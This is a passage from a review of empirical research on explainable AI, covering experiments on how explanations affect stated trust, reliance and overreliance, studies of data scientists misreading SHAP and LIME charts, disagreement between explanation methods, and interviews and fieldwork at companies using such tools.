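Experiments need more than one measure of trust, because an explanation can change what people say about a model without changing what they do, or change what they do without improving their decisions. *Stated trust* is what participants report, usually by rating statements in a questionnaire. *Reliance* is how often they follow the model's advice. To learn whether trust is warranted, researchers must also check whether participants follow good advice more often than bad. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses *overreliance* to mean failing to correct a wrong prediction and *underreliance* to mean failing to accept a correct one.

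Explanations can improve people's decisions without making them better at spotting the model's mistakes. Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants. Without explanations, an employee accepts 60 of the 80 correct predictions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she decides 70 cases correctly. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the correct predictions and 18 of the wrong ones, so she decides 78 correctly. Her accuracy has risen, but she now catches only 2 of the model's mistakes instead of 10, and she would have decided 80 cases correctly by accepting every prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises this problem about studies in which explanations seemed to help. Many experimenters avoid it by showing equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so that accepting everything scores only 50%.

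Studies disagree on whether explanations increase the trust people report. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people reported more trust in an optimisation system when it came with an explanation, whether in pictures, rules or prose. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of about 200 people, explanations affected neither participants' confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence was 5.78 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty.

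### Faithful and random explanations

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied model quality and explanation quality separately. They asked 327 people to imagine running a company's social media pages and looking for offensive tweets, and 286 gave valid responses. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, labelled them again with a classifier's help, and then answered a 19-item trust questionnaire.

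The researchers used three classifiers. The first, a neural network, was right 97% of the time. The second, a logistic regression, was right 76% of the time, after they had made it worse by setting all its weights to 1 or −1. The third was the same kind of network as the first, but trained on reversed labels, so it was right only 3% of the time.

The explanations highlighted four words in each tweet. For the two networks, the faithful highlights came from L2X, a separately trained selector that picks the most decisive words. For the logistic regression, they came from the classifier's own coefficients. Other participants saw four random words highlighted, or no highlights. To check fidelity, the researchers cut each tweet down to the highlighted words and ran the classifier again. The prediction stayed the same for 97% to 100% of tweets with the faithful highlights and for 72% to 77% with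 the random ones.

The table gives average stated trust on a five-point scale:

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful explanation | Random explanation | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected stated trust more than the explanation's fidelity did. Every version of a more accurate classifier scored higher on trust than every version of a less accurate one, and none of the explanations raised trust above the level without an explanation. Fidelity mattered only for the 76% classifier, where random highlights lowered trust and faithful ones did not.

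That is also the only row in which the faithful explanation came from the classifier itself. When a second model supplied the highlights, people reported about the same trust in faithful highlights as in random ones. The classifiers also differed in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the source of the highlights explains the difference.

Papenmeier and colleagues also measured how often people changed a correct label to match a wrong prediction, as a share of their opportunities to do so. For the 97% classifier, the rate was 36% with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. The group without highlights reported the most trust but was the least likely to adopt the classifier's mistakes. For the 76% classifier, the three rates were almost equal, at 12%, 13% and 11%.

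The behavioural measure is noisy. The best classifier made about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, and each condition had only about 32 people, so the difference between 36% and 6% represents roughly ten people. Papenmeier and colleagues call these results ambiguous. If the effect is real, faithful explanations led people to accept more errors, which is worrying.

### Law students and a biased bail model

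Random words are easy to recognise as a bad explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues suggested testing explanations that look sensible but don't describe the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested such explanations on law students, and their Theorem 3.1 proves that these explanations can have perfect fidelity.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first showed 47 students the 37 features in a data set on US defendants released on bail, and asked which ones a model should and shouldn't use. All the students ruled out race and gender. Their favourite features were whether a defendant had been in jail before and whether he had previously failed to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the favourite features. It predicted with 83% accuracy whether a defendant would flee or reoffend.

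The model was a readable set of if-then rules, so some participants could see the model itself while others saw one of three surrogates. In all, 41 students took part. Each answered whether, based on what they saw, they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Race and gender | The favourite features | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
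| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. The second surrogate led to almost the same verdict as the model itself, so seeing a surrogate was not enough to mislead the students. The other two surrogates misled them by leaving out race and gender, and the students' written reasons also focused on those features. A bank could therefore strongly influence whether its reviewers trusted the model by choosing among surrogates of nearly equal fidelity.

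Lakkaraju and Bastani told participants beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Most of those who saw the first or third surrogate still trusted the model. The experiment had no group that went without the warning, so it is unknown whether the warning had any effect.

Each group had only about ten people. The 9.1% is probably one student in eleven, and if the 70% is seven in ten, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. The difference between one in eleven and seven in ten is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 70% and 88% could be. The students answered a hypothetical question and never used the model to decide a case.

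Another six students could explore the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. One of the six trusted it. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that interactive explanations solve the problem, and users have to think of the right question.

An explanation can also lower trust in a bad model. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with a biased image classifier for huskies and wolves. Significantly fewer people trusted the classifier after seeing an explanation that highlighted the bias. The explanation helped because it included the feature people objected to.

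### Placebo and implausible explanations

An explanation may persuade people whatever its content. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even when the reason gave no information. The quality of the reason mattered only when granting the request had larger consequences.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a program that gives nutrition advice. Thirty people in a laboratory received no explanation, a real one or a placebo that conveyed no information. Participants reported similar levels of trust with placebo and real explanations. With thirty people in three groups, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

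Other experiments suggest that people do react to an explanation's content, but mainly to whether it makes sense to them. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested explanations of an image classifier. When the explanations were less meaningful to people, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A faithful explanation could therefore reduce deserved trust in a model that works well but in an unfamiliar way.

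Explanations that merely sound plausible don't always persuade people, either. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful to the AI. Fewer of them followed the AI than in the group without explanations, and participants tended to stick with their own intuition.

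People may need something to compare an explanation with to notice that it is unfaithful. In Sharma, Siu and colleagues' *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), when participants ranked a language model's responses against each other, they trusted those with deliberately unfaithful explanations less. When they saw responses in isolation, they rated both kinds as equally trustworthy. The bank's employee also sees explanations in isolation, since she gets one set of reasons for each applicant.

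### Explanations of wrong predictions

The most important test of warranted trust is what people do when the model is wrong. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, had six radiologists judge whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. Every scan came with a model's prediction, and the researchers chose the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. For a third of the cases, the radiologists saw only the prediction. For another third, they also saw scores for features such as roundness, and for the rest, they saw typical example images as well as the scores.

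The radiologists did best with the fullest explanation when the model was right, but that explanation made them less accurate when the model was wrong. Their confidence in the wrong prediction also tended to rise as the explanation became fuller. This model computes the scores and examples as part of making its prediction, so there is a risk of overreliance even without a second model. The study was very small, and the radiologists had less information than they would in a hospital.

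Local explanations also failed to help in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). Participants were right 63% of the time and the AI 75%. Showing the AI's confidence in each prediction helped people trust it more when it was more likely to be right. Showing a local explanation didn't, and if anything slightly lowered the accuracy of the decisions they made with the AI's help.

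The same explanation can mislead one audience more than another. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants answered a question, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. When a wrong suggestion came with a bar chart, people with experience switched to it 59.0% of the time.

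Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested an arrangement close to the bank's, in which one language model explained another's answers. DeepSeek R1 answered maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and DeepSeek V3 then wrote explanations of its answers. The participants, in five groups of 25, were high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged four correct and four incorrect answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

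| What came with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| V3's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| V3's arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

V3's one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. Its two-sided argument helped them most to reject wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, since the summary of R1's reasoning also raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less. With about 200 judgements per group, each accuracy figure also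 has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so even the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% could be due to chance.

Participants also rated 83.0% of V3's one-sided arguments as helping them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of R1's reasoning traces. A trace isn't necessarily a faithful record of what R1 did, but R1 produced it before answering, whereas V3, a different model, wrote its argument afterward to justify the answer. If these ratings are typical, people's sense that an explanation helps them understand how a model reached its answer is a poor guide to whether the explanation came from that model.

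Explanations seem to matter less to people who can check an answer themselves. When participants in Palod and colleagues' study said they knew the solution, they were most accurate (80.0%) with the answer alone. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of responses, one objectively better than the other, from a system that looks up documents before answering. Their participants' trust didn't always match the quality of the responses, and some who felt they knew the topic dismissed or overlooked the explanations.

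### Showing people the model itself

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model's predictions when they can read the model directly. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box. Its predictions for the typical apartments were the same in every condition.

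People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though participants would have been more accurate on average if they had simply followed the model. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients also reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

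The researchers also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw the model as a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted participants from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared.

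The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model after making their own estimate:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, the weight they gave the prediction is 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the two-feature readable model's predictions as to the eight-feature black box's. People who saw a readable model corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had looked at each apartment before seeing the model. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach later drew the lesson that "our intuition about intelligibility can be wrong."

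A readable model had clear advantages in an experiment on credit. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. A quarter received no explanation. Another quarter saw the points system of a simple model, including the score needed for approval. The rest were refused by a neural network and saw either Shapley values or two "what if" statements about the amount and duration of the loan.

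Participants rated how well they could change the outcome and predict other decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then answered two test questions on each ability:

| Explanation | Felt able to change the outcome | Correct answers (of 2) | Felt able to predict other decisions | Correct answers (of 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
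| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| "What if" statements | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

Shapley values made people feel more able to change the outcome and to predict other decisions, but their test scores barely differed from those of people given no explanation. One question was whether to ask for a smaller or larger loan, and the right answer was larger. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems suggest that people can't tell from a feature's share in a refusal what changing that feature would do.

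Shapley values did best on a different test, which asked whether particular features had counted for or against the applicant. People who saw them got an average of 1.52 of 2 questions right, compared with 1.36 for the points system and 1.06 for no explanation. Shapley values may be a reasonable way to tell an applicant what counted against her, but not what to do next. The points system contained more information than the other explanations, so its advantage doesn't come only from being the actual model. John-Mathews notes that the experiment compares whole techniques, not ways of presenting the same explanation.

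### When explanations improved decisions

Some explanations do help people tell good predictions from bad ones. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen et al., 2023) compared feature-based and example-based explanations. Feature-based explanations increased overreliance and didn't improve decisions. Example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people and the AI together do better than either alone. They also helped people recognize when a prediction was unreliable. In the bank, the employee would see similar past borrowers and whether they repaid, which is evidence about the applicant as well as the model.

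*Selective Explanations* (2023) used human input to decide which parts of an explanation to show. This reduced overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5% in a study with randomly chosen test cases, but had no significant effect in another study with a fixed set of cases. One reason for the reduction may be that, when the AI was wrong, more of the highlighted words supported the correct answer (43.5%, up from 35.9%). Selection can therefore make an explanation more useful even though it shows less of what the model relied on.

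Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer. This fits the results for examples and for Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments, which gave people grounds for rejecting an answer. It also means better decisions aren't evidence that an explanation is faithful. V3's two-sided arguments would have been just as useful if R1 had reached its answers in a completely different way.

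### Telling people how good the explanation is

If people can't judge an explanation's quality, one remedy is to tell them how good it is. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI models that answer questions about images. Participants were given the question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, a situation a blind user might face. They had to decide whether the answer was correct or say they were unsure.

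The researchers gave each explanation two scores. *Visual fidelity* is the share of the explanation's details that another model can confirm in the image. *Contrastiveness* is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. In one example, a model answered "noon" for a photograph taken in the afternoon and cited shadows that suggested a high sun. The explanation scored 0.50 for visual fidelity and 0.57 for contrastiveness, a product of about 0.29.

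Thirty people took part in each condition for each of two data sets, and half of the model's answers they saw were right. On one data set, adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced overreliance by 15.4 points and underreliance by 5.3. Random scores didn't help in the same way, so the benefit came from the information in the scores.

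But participants didn't seem to care what the scores measured. When He and colleagues relabeled the same numbers, for example as a general "AI confidence", the results hardly changed. Participants' accuracy depended mostly on how well the numbers predicted whether the answer was correct, which accounted for about 60% of the variation.

The visual fidelity measure from He and colleagues compares an explanation with the image, not with the model that answered. It is useful because explanations of wrong answers tend to contain false details. A surrogate's fidelity has no such direct connection with whether a prediction is right. Displaying an overall figure such as 92% can't help the employee tell a good prediction from a bad one, because the figure is the same for every applicant.

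Flagging each disagreement between the two models would help a little. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the bank's model was right in 790 of the 920 cases where its surrogate agreed with it (86%) and in 60 of the 80 cases where they disagreed (75%). The employee should still usually accept the prediction when the models disagree, but she would know to disregard the surrogate's reasons. If she read fidelity as confidence in the prediction, as participants in the study by He and colleagues might have, she would trust the model too much.

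In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of disclosure with a representative UK sample of 418 people. Participants judged 15 predictions about skin lesions, each with a risk score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. Before they started, one group learned that a slight rotation or blur could greatly change the prediction and the map. Other groups saw good examples, bad examples, both or none.

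Of these introductions, only the warning about limitations reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's actual performance. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. People's judgements also didn't become steadily better calibrated as they worked through the cases, so a bank's employees may not learn how far to trust the model from a short period of use.

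*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) compared explanations that differed in faithfulness and in agreement with expert knowledge. Laypeople tended to trust more faithful explanations more, while experts tended to trust explanations more when they agreed with what the experts already knew. Experienced credit officers might therefore be the hardest to warn about a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

None of these studies isolates the effect of knowing that a second model produced the explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani's participants knew they were looking at an explanation of a black box, and apparently saw the explanation's fidelity, but the three surrogates' fidelities were too similar to show whether the figure affected trust. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers told only some participants that a different model had produced the explanation.

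The most direct test of how using a separate model for explanations affects trust would be to vary what people are told about that model. The experiment would be easy to run. Everyone would see the same predictions and the same reasons. One group would read only "reasons for this decision", a second would also learn that a separate model had produced the reasons, and a third would also learn how often that model matched the predictive model. Researchers would then compare stated trust and how often each group accepted right and wrong predictions. They couldn't assume that the first group already knew about the second model, since even data scientists misread explanation tools.

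## Interviews and surveys of data scientists

Data scientists choose the explanation tools, run them and pass the results on to managers, auditors and customers. If they misread an explanation, the people who rely on them will probably misread it too.

### The model, the data or the world

Suppose the bank's explanation program ranks card balances as the main reason for refusals. A data scientist could take this as a claim about the predictive model (it gives high balances a lot of weight), about the data (past borrowers with high balances defaulted more often) or about causes (an applicant who pays off her cards becomes less likely to default). SHAP and LIME support only the claim about the predictive model, and only as far as the explanation model describes the predictive model accurately.

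A claim can be true of a model and its data but false as an account of cause and effect. Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when?*, recount a case from Caruana in which a neural network learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk. Those patients did have fewer readmissions, but because doctors knew they were vulnerable and treated them more aggressively, not because asthma protected them. A hospital that relaxed their care because of the model would have put them in danger.

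Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of a technology and consulting company, all of whom had explained an AI system to someone else. The people they explained it to wanted to know how a model worked, what data it came from and what the business should do with its output. These questions roughly correspond to the three claims. The researchers interviewed no clients, so their account of the clients' side is second-hand.

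### Misreading the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested how well data scientists understood two popular tools. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then planted several of these problems in US census records from 1994 and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000.

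Eleven people explored the data and a model in person. Five of them saw SHAP charts of a gradient-boosted model, so a second model explained the first. The other six saw the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM), which are the predictive model itself. The two models were almost equally accurate (90.4% and 90.7%). The table shows how many people recognised each problem:

| Problem | Recognised by (of 11) |
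| --- | --- |
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit current predictions | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants recognised about 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages had made the model predict unusually high incomes at age 38. One participant who saw this in the GAM's curve said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The curve showed exactly how the model behaved, but the participant wrongly accepted it as a fact about incomes. Higher fidelity couldn't have prevented that mistake.

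Kaur and colleagues then surveyed data scientists more widely and kept 197 of 253 responses. Each person saw charts from one of the two tools and had to describe what the axes meant. The table shows how well they described the axis that gives the importance score:

| Description of the score | One prediction | Effect of one feature | Ranking for the whole model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
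| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

Those who misinterpreted the score often thought it was the model's prediction or the label in the data. Some who only repeated the title may have understood more than they wrote, but even on a generous reading, about half misunderstood each chart. People who saw the GAM correctly answered more factual questions about the charts than people who saw SHAP.

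About half the respondents saw nonsensical explanations. The researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. The nonsensical explanations made no significant difference to whether people thought the model was ready to deploy. Across all groups, 18.3% rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, which leaves about two-thirds in favour.

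Respondents who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were. Their confidence in the explanations should have fallen instead, because the models were the same for both groups and only the explanations had changed. In the SHAP group, people therefore blamed the predictive model for a fault in its explanation.

Some respondents made up real-world explanations to fit the charts. One who saw real SHAP charts thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. Another was rightly suspicious of the peak for people in their late thirties, but attributed it to a boom that had favoured one group. The researchers had created the peak by filling in ages.

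People with more machine-learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. The others may have been willing partly because of the setting. They had volunteered in return for a $20 gift card, they couldn't run their own tests on the data, and nobody was going to use the model. The survey is better evidence that data scientists misread these charts than that they would release a bad model at work.

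### When two explanations conflict

Running several explanation tools may not guard against misreading one of them, because their explanations can disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All 25 already used these tools regularly, so the figures don't apply to data scientists in general.

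The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest (21 of 25), whether each feature counted for or against the outcome (19) and the order of the top features (18). But 24 of them said the importance values weren't comparable, because LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP gives shares of the output. So they evidently knew that each tool produced its own kind of approximation, but they still expected both to pick out the same top features, which is reasonable only if the tools measure the same thing.

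Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. Suppose one tool explains the bank's refusal by card balances, late payments and postcode, in that order, and finds that all three lowered the score. Another tool lists card balances, postcode and late payments, and finds that postcode raised the score. The measures give:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1.00 |
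| Rank agreement | Share in both lists and in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists and with the same direction | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Overall order of chosen features, from −1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 0.67 |

A vendor could truthfully report that these two tools agree completely on the top three features, even though they disagree about whether the applicant's postcode helped or hurt her.

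The researchers applied the measures to six explanation methods on four data sets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients' and SmoothGrad's rankings of single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

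Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different mistakes. But some of the disagreement probably doesn't come from mistakes. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad and disagreed with Integrated Gradients. Han and colleagues' later theory would predict this, because Integrated Gradients uses a different neighbourhood from the other two.

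In a separate study, 25 people, about half of them from universities, compared pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. When they thought two explanations conflicted, they could rely on either one or say that it depended. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts it was part of and gradient times input in 7.0% of its own. Their main reasons, none of which involved checking the explanation against the model, were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with their own intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

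Fourteen of the participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules for choosing a method, such as ease of use, five had no way to decide, and only two proposed a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no answer, but this is 12 of 14 people, too small a sample for a precise percentage. The responses do show that some practitioners choose between explanations without testing either.

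One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to train the predictive model so that they agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This would spare data scientists from choosing between conflicting explanations, but it wouldn't by itself make the explanations faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Builders, breakers and consumers

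Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, health care and transport. They describe three roles:

- *Model builders* design and test the model.
- *Model breakers* look for faults in it. They include domain experts, product managers and auditors.
- *Model consumers* use its output to make decisions.

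In the bank, these could be the data scientist, the compliance officer and the employee who handles the refused applicant's file. One person can have several roles.

The interviewees said little about surrogates for whole models. Many had tried LIME and SHAP but were generally uneasy about them because the methods were unstable and opaque. A data scientist in finance found LIME "highly volatile" because its results differed greatly on each run. The same person found SHAP consistent but called it "an attempt to make an estimate" and didn't think consistency was necessarily enough. That caution is justified, since LIME's explanations of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos' housing model were consistent but poor.

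Model builders felt they had to either build a transparent model or extract a readable one from a black box, because they needed to explain it to others. Many called this a major "pain point". One said that colleagues were still "scared" to adopt black boxes, and a data scientist working on intensive care doubted that clinicians would ever use a model without an explanation. Another team compromised by constraining its model so that higher grades or test scores could never lower the prediction. Users could rely on this guarantee about the predictive model itself without reading all of it or trusting a second model.

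Some companies built models mainly to learn something, and cared less about the predictions. One interviewee modelled which features of a social media service were associated with users returning, and another wanted to know why oil pumps failed. Using a second model to explain the first adds another possible source of error to this kind of work. The explanation must describe the model accurately, the model must describe the data accurately, and the relationship must be causal if a manager is going to act on it. If a black box predicts pump failures better than a simple model but its explanation leaves out whatever made it better, the company gets better warnings but learns no more about why the pumps fail.

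A consultant said that the top features were usually banal, and that things "the business could influence" were to be found around the fifth or sixth. This treats a ranking of feature importance as a ranking of causes. A doctor who built hospital models had been reluctant to show explanations because people might read them this way. He changed his mind after concluding that clinicians can tell a symptom from a cause, and so know that correcting a patient's heart rate doesn't cure the underlying disease. A bank's sales staff, who want to turn refused loans into approved ones, may not make that distinction.

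Almost all the interviewees talked about trust, often meaning trust between colleagues. Model builders used explanations to persuade others in the company that their work had value. One who had spent years modelling customers said that winning over the audit, legal and compliance teams gave his team more freedom in the types of model it could use. Another interviewee said interpretability is "about communication between people".

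A few data scientists said that just including an explanation reassured people, because it showed diligence. An unfaithful explanation would provide this reassurance as well as a faithful one. It could also do lasting harm, because colleagues who trust a team because of its explanations may check its next model less closely.

Hong and colleagues recruited interviewees by contacting people they knew in industry and asking them to recommend others. A sample like this can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. Most of the interviewees were model builders, so the study mainly records what builders believed about their colleagues' trust, not whether that trust was warranted.

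### Who receives the explanations

The people affected by a model's decisions often don't see an explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) is based on interviews with about 50 people at some 30 organisations. About 20 of them didn't yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 described how their organisations did. Most explanations went to the model's own engineers, who used them to find faults before release. None of the interviewees had deployed a global explanation, though some had studied them in research.

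Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of local explanations in use. Five went to engineers, and the other three went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. In those three cases, the organisation judged the explanations by completeness (whether the shares assigned to the features add up). Exact Shapley values always pass this test, so passing it doesn't show whether they would help a loan officer predict what the model will do with the next applicant.

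Organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. One company that worked with lenders had risk analysts check, before launch, that the model used the same features a person would. It used Shapley values routinely, but found that LIME's explanations were often unexpected and didn't match human intuition. Unexpected explanations may be the most useful kind, though. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier was valuable because it showed that the classifier used the word "Posting" to identify atheists, which no sensible person would do. A company that chooses tools to match its experts' intuition may therefore hide its model's most important faults.

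When an explanation looks wrong to an expert, the explanation, the model or the expert's beliefs may be wrong, and the expert can't determine which by relying on intuition. Running the model on altered inputs can at least show whether the explanation describes the model correctly.

The organisations said they didn't show explanations to the public because these could reflect accidental correlations, take too long to compute or reveal private data. Many also wanted to find causal factors, which one chief scientist called "the holy grail of explainability", but the tools don't identify them.

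### A survey from 2026

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that explanations rarely affect real work and that people often generate and then discard them. They surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods. About 70% were academics and only six worked in industry, so the results are a weak guide to what companies do.

The most common goals were to understand patterns in the data and to increase trust, each chosen by 20 of the 34. Eighteen wanted to debug or improve a model, and only three mentioned complying with regulations. Post-hoc methods explain a model, so anyone who uses them to study data also has to check that the model has learned the data's real patterns.

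More respondents chose explanation methods because they were easy to use or well documented (18 people) or popular (16) than because rigorous research supported them (10). To judge whether explanations were correct, 15 compared them with expert knowledge and 12 used a quantitative measure. Five didn't check but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and three didn't check and didn't know whether they were correct. Fifteen said not knowing how to check the quality of explanations had been a problem.

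The survey only partly supports the claim that explanations have little effect. Thirteen respondents had trouble fitting them into their existing work, but 26 said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that users can be enthusiastic about tools they misunderstand, as Kaur and colleagues found. A survey of this kind can't show how much effect explanations have, because it doesn't record what people would have decided without them.

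Nine participants had used only interpretable models, and seven of them said the models' explanations had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 who used post-hoc methods. The difference could easily be due to chance, and people may choose interpretable models for problems that are easier to explain.

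## Fieldwork inside companies

A researcher inside a company can watch colleagues decide whether to use a model, whereas surveys record what people think of explanations. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes fieldwork at a US e-commerce and media company that owned more than 100 smaller businesses. Passi worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, and his colleagues knew he was also studying them. He and Jackson collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes, and they changed all the names. Passi's job gave him access to ordinary project meetings, but it also made business staff reluctant to criticise his team. Some instead made remarks like "your team did its best".

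Passi and Jackson describe two projects in detail and don't report a separate explanation model in either. But the projects show what colleagues wanted from an explanation, and what happened to the modelling work when they didn't get one they could accept.

### Predicting which customers will cancel

One of the smaller businesses sold online customer-management services to clinics, car dealers and other firms, and wanted to know which customers were about to cancel. Two data scientists each built a model, with accuracy measured as the share of flagged customers who went on to cancel. One model used two years of monthly subscription records and was about 20% accurate. The other used daily records of what customers did on the platform and was about 30% accurate.

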